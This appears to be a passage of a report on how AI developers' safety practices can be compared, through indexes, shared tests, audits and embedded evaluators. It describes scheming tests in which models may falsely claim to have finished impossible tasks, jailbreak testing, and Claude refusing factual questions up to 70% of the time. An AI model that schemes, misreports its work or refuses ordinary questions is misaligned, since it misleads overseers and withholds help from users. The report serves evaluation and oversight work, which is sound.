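The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has gone further than the American states in standardizing the questions. Since February 2025 it has run a voluntary questionnaire for companies that follow the Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. Every company gets the same questions, on subjects such as identifying risks, securing models and handling incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

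Readers can therefore find two companies' answers on the same subject in the same place, without searching through hundreds of pages. But most of the questions are open-ended, so each company answers in its own words. When asked how it defines and classifies risks, each could truthfully describe its own thresholds, and the labels would match no better than they do in the system cards.

Narrower questions would make the reports easier to compare. The OECD could ask whether anyone outside the company tested the model without its safeguards before release, how many days they had, and whether they were free to publish what they found. Companies could answer each question with yes, no or a number, and a hospital could compare the answers without needing to know any biology.

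## Can developers be compared without a common format?

Outsiders can compare developers without a common format by grading the documents that companies already publish or by running their own tests on the models. People have tried both, and the results are more useful for some questions than for others.

### Grading unlike documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. The Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and whether it protects whistleblowers. They used system cards, safety frameworks, research papers, news reports and outside benchmark results available by 3 June 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters that public documents tend to omit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered,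 but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The staff arranged the evidence by indicator and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), against an absolute standard rather than on a curve. Indicators had no fixed weights within a domain, so an expert could give one much more weight than another. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

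| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
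| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The top three companies would stay in the same order under almost any weighting of the domains, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. (Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ for risk assessment, where the Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead.) Further down, the order depends on the weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank below Meta overall but did better on current harms. xAI ranks below both Chinese companies but did better than they did on risk assessment and safety frameworks.

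The letter grades are less reliable than the ranking. The Institute gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C in its table but a C+, which is worth 2.3, in its text. In the table, a company seems to receive a grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value. If the Institute had rounded to the nearest grade instead, Anthropic would have a B-, and only one company, Mistral, would fail instead of three.

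Small gaps between scores mean very little. If five experts graded a domain and one of them raised a single grade by one step, the company's overall score would rise by 0.3 / (5 × 6), or 0.01, which is the difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Closing the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic would take about 38 such changes. The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

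Limited evidence is the bigger difficulty. The Institute can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. In the governance domain, experts interpreted the lack of information about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral differently. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

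Companies earn credit on a few indicators for their cooperation or opinions. One is whether a company answered the Institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could guard well against biological weapons and still disagree with the statement.

The Index does not grade biological risk separately, so its grades can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI handles that risk better. Biological tests fall under risk assessment, along with bug bounties and outside reviews. In places, the experts' comments are more informative than the grades. For example, the experts found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

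### Scoring openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower question, how much companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on what went into a model, such as data and computing, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each.

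A company can get a high score without being careful, or even open about safety. Only ten indicators fall under the headings of risks and of safeguards built into the model. Others cover how much water the developer used in training and how it organizes its staff. A company could therefore score 90 without publishing anything under those two headings.

The score also depends on how much a company cooperates. Wan and colleagues asked companies to prepare transparency reports, and collected the information themselves for six that didn't, including Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

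The average fell from 58 in 2024, but part of the fall may come from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. Some companies also became less open. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computation it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

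One of the most useful results doesn't depend on a total score. Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, as well as others that OpenAI didn't. The two exceptions concerned a bug bounty for AI and a policy on keeping and deleting users' data. Unless a reader cares mainly about those two things, Anthropic was the more open company by this measure, however the reader weights the indicators.

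The two indexes sometimes rank developers differently. OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind in the Safety Index but behind Google in the Transparency Index. xAI ranks above DeepSeek on safety but below it on transparency. These results don't contradict each other, since the indexes measure different things about half a year apart, but a buyer who checked only one could be misled.

Both indexes in effect use a common format, because each has a fixed list of indicators to fill in. The Institute's staff filled in its 37 indicators mostly from public documents, while most of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index supplied their own information for its 100. Both methods are slow, and the 2025 Transparency Index took its team a year.

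### Putting ten models on one scale

Numbers from published tests might seem more objective than grades. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) converted public evidence on ten models into seven indicators, on which a higher number is always better. The indicators were capability, resistance to a single jailbreak attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), privacy, transparency and auditability.

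Ulurmak and Kurban had to estimate 13 of the 70 values, or about 19%. Five of the seven values for xAI's Grok 4 were estimates, while GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had none. In a separate table on the sources of the values, they label 27 entries as estimated, including eight of the ten for resistance to 100 attempts. They treat this classification as distinct from the first, but it suggests that few developers had published the figure that matters most against a persistent attacker.

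The values aren't necessarily comparable either. GPT-5.3 has a higher value than Meta's Llama 4 for resisting one attempt (0.95 versus 0.84) but a lower one for resisting 100 (0.40 versus 0.52). The table of sources labels both 100-attempt values as estimated, so Llama 4's apparent advantage against a determined attacker may come from the estimates or from weaker attacks.

GPT-5.3's two values are also hard to reconcile. A model with a 0.95 chance of resisting each of 100 independent attempts would resist all of them 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), far below the reported 40%. The attempts may not have been independent, because some requests fail however often an attacker repeats them, or the two values may come from different tests.

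Ulurmak and Kurban warn that rescaling results doesn't make the underlying tests equivalent. Fahrenheit can be converted to Celsius because both measure temperature, but no formula can convert a refusal rate on easy attacks into a refusal rate on hard ones unless someone has run both sets of attacks on the same models. Ulurmak and Kurban sensibly present their table as an illustration and not a ranking, though someone who saw only the table could easily miss that.

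### What happened when investors relied on ratings

Investors have had the same problem for decades. Rating agencies score companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, using disclosures that are often voluntary and follow competing standards. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies.

The correlations between pairs of agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two agencies' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. At 0.54, one agency's scores account for about 29% of the variation in another's. By contrast, credit ratings of companies from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

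Berg and colleagues sorted the ESG agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out why the agencies disagreed. They statistically estimated the weight each agency gave each category, then split the disagreement into three parts. The last column of the table gives a similar choice for people who rate AI developers.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from ESG ratings | Similar choice in AI |
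|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Judging labor practices by staff turnover or by lawsuits | Judging safeguards by one attack or by 100 |
| Scope | 38% | Counting a company's lobbying or leaving it out | Counting water use or leaving it out |
| Weight | 6% | Giving labor practices more or less importance than lobbying | Giving existential safety more or less importance than current harms |

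The weights, which critics of a ranking often dispute, explained little of the disagreement. Most of it would have remained even if all six agencies had agreed on how important each category was. Berg and colleagues got similar results with another set of categories and with data from 2017.

They also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it well in every category. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after they controlled for the company and the category. The Safety Index could have the same weakness, because an expert who trusts Anthropic might give it the benefit of the doubt in several domains. Outsiders can't check this without the experts' individual grades.

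Conflicting ratings also weaken the argument from competition. Berg and colleagues point out that companies get mixed signals about which improvements the market will reward, so they may invest too little in any of them. An AI developer that rises in one index and falls in another has the same problem.

A standard reporting format alone might not have fixed ESG ratings. If every company reported both its staff turnover and its lawsuits in the same form, one agency could still use turnover and another lawsuits. Credit agencies can rely on mature accounting standards, but they also have a much clearer question to answer, which is how likely a borrower is to default. ESG agencies have to decide what good performance means, and so do people who rate AI safety.

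Berg and colleagues recommend harmonizing what companies disclose, so that rating agencies at least start from reliable data, but they don't want to harmonize the ratings themselves. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that a standard rating would entrench an imperfect measure, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage research on better ones. The same division might suit AI, with developers reporting the same basic facts and rival groups of experts debating what those facts mean.

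### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Tests that an outsider runs on several models avoid much of this trouble. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that were outside the models and would have interfered with the tests.

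The Claude models refused to answer factual questions up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 refused far less often. On a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made more false statements. On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Which company did better therefore depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer, and a hospital and a quiz writer might reasonably disagree about that.

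OpenAI also tested for scheming, which here meant acting against the developer's or user's intentions, or lying about it afterward. It used 13 artificial scenarios, such as an impossible programming task that the model might falsely claim to have finished, and ran each one 100 times. Overall, the two companies' models performed almost the same.

But an average over 13 scenarios can hide differences between them. A model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the others would have the same 7.7% average as a model that schemed 7.7% of the time in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also reported the number of scenarios in which the scheming rate was below certain thresholds.

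OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as exact comparisons, partly because it had developed almost all the scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models. Claude might have had different weaknesses that nobody looked for. A test of whether users could talk a model out of its instructions, in which Claude did slightly better than o3, had the same problem, because people had found the difficult conversations by attacking particular models and OpenAI then replayed them to the others.

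Automatic grading caused errors too. On one set of jailbreaks, the Claude models appeared slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's staff read the answers, they attributed most of the gap to the grader, which often marked a polite redirection as a failure and a blunt refusal as a success. Claude redirected users more often. A common test can favor the company whose model answers in the style the grader expects.

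Testing models under equal conditions can also leave out a real safeguard. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models add a "developer message", instructions that rank above anything the user writes. Claude had no similar mechanism, so OpenAI left the message out of its main comparison on a test where a math tutor wasn't supposed to give away answers. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. Leaving it out was fairer to Claude as a model, but a school choosing between the two products would probably want the scores with the message.

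Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, self-preservation and support for human misuse, among other things. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini in line with its own models. OpenAI accepted that the tests had found room for improvement elsewhere, including in how readily its models cooperated with misuse.

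The exercise showed that two rivals could test each other's models without sharing a reporting format. Its results dated quickly, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time it published them. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought more standardized software would make them easier to repeat. It suggested that independent evaluators could be particularly useful there.

### A common test of guessing

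Independent companies now run some tests on each new model soon after its release. One of them, Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. It takes the questions that the model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

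Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). It reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Readers could not have made such a comparison from the companies' system cards.

Even here, the conditions differed, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort. Effort might affect how willing a model is to guess, so the 9-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which ran at the same setting, is easier to interpret than the 39-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. The larger gap may still be mostly real, but someone would have to run the models at several settings to find out.

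The definition can also assign a higher hallucination rate to a model that gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten, for a rate of 100%. Another answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on 12 and declines the remaining 48, for a rate of 20%. The second model's rate is five times lower, even though it gave two more wrong answers. Both the rate and the number of wrong answers are worth reporting.

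A shared test like this one meets the conditions for comparison better than almost anything in the developers' own documents. However, it covers only guessing about facts, which isn't the behavior that worries people most about frontier models. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons is harder to do from outside, because a public product's filters may block the questions. The tester then needs the developer's permission to switch the filters off.

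### What tests can't show

Some safety practices don't affect a model's answers. If a developer protected its model's weights poorly against theft, the model would still score the same on every test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk comes from a company's computing hardware and decisions as well as its models, so isolated tests can't show whether the company is safe. It calls the mistake of judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error".

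Security is the clearest example of a practice that is hard to compare unless companies disclose it. The Future of Life Institute omitted spending on protecting model weights from its Safety Index because companies rarely disclose it. An outsider could test a company's security by trying to break in, but that would be illegal without permission, and a failed attempt wouldn't show that other attackers would fail too.

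Tests of public products also come too late to show how a company uses a model internally, since its staff may have the model weeks before anyone outside can try it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. OpenAI may look worse than its rivals on this point only because it disclosed this information.

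Internal decisions are even harder to observe. Suppose two companies release equally safe models, but one delayed its release for a month after a worrying result and the other found no problem because it checked very little. A test of the finished models would rate them equally. The difference in care might matter a great deal for the next release, when the careless company could miss a serious problem.

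Safety frameworks also promise many safeguards that don't exist yet, and no one can test those. An outsider can ask whether the company has started building a safeguard, who is responsible for it and how much funding it has, but the answers are in the company's records, and testing its current model won't reveal them.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see internal records and interview staff as well as test models. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI developers and could get more work if the proposal were widely adopted, but the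 gaps they describe are real.

Audits could be as hard to compare as system cards, because outside evaluators usually get access through individual contracts, and a developer can influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want each report to state the conditions under which its findings would stop being valid, and they want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

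### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let some evaluators see much more. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
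| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | The evaluators publish independently |
| Company's powers | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Evaluators with that access could find out things that no benchmark measures, such as whether staff raised concerns before a release and how managers responded. This would fill part of the gap in evidence about internal decisions. It would probably provide less evidence about security, unless the evaluators include people who know how to assess it. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so outside reports on Claude may not all rest on the same evidence.

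OpenAI has brought in more organizations, which could provide a wider range of expertise. But an agreed scope can leave out an awkward subject, and a delay can matter to a buyer who has to choose a product this month. Redactions are a problem at both companies because readers can't tell whether the missing passage would have changed their opinion. An evaluator could help by saying what kind of information the company removed and whether the conclusions still hold without it.

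The announced terms concern access and publication but don't appear to commit the evaluators to a common report format. Apollo Research might write about AI scheming at OpenAI while METR writes about internal decisions at Anthropic. Even if both reports were excellent, a reader couldn't use them to tell which company is more careful.

METR is in the best position to do better, since it works inside both companies. It could ask each the same questions, such as how long staff used the latest model before outside testing finished and who had the power to stop its release, and publish the answers under the same headings. It would also have to say where its access differed, or readers might assume METR had found nothing wrong in an area that OpenAI had kept out of scope.
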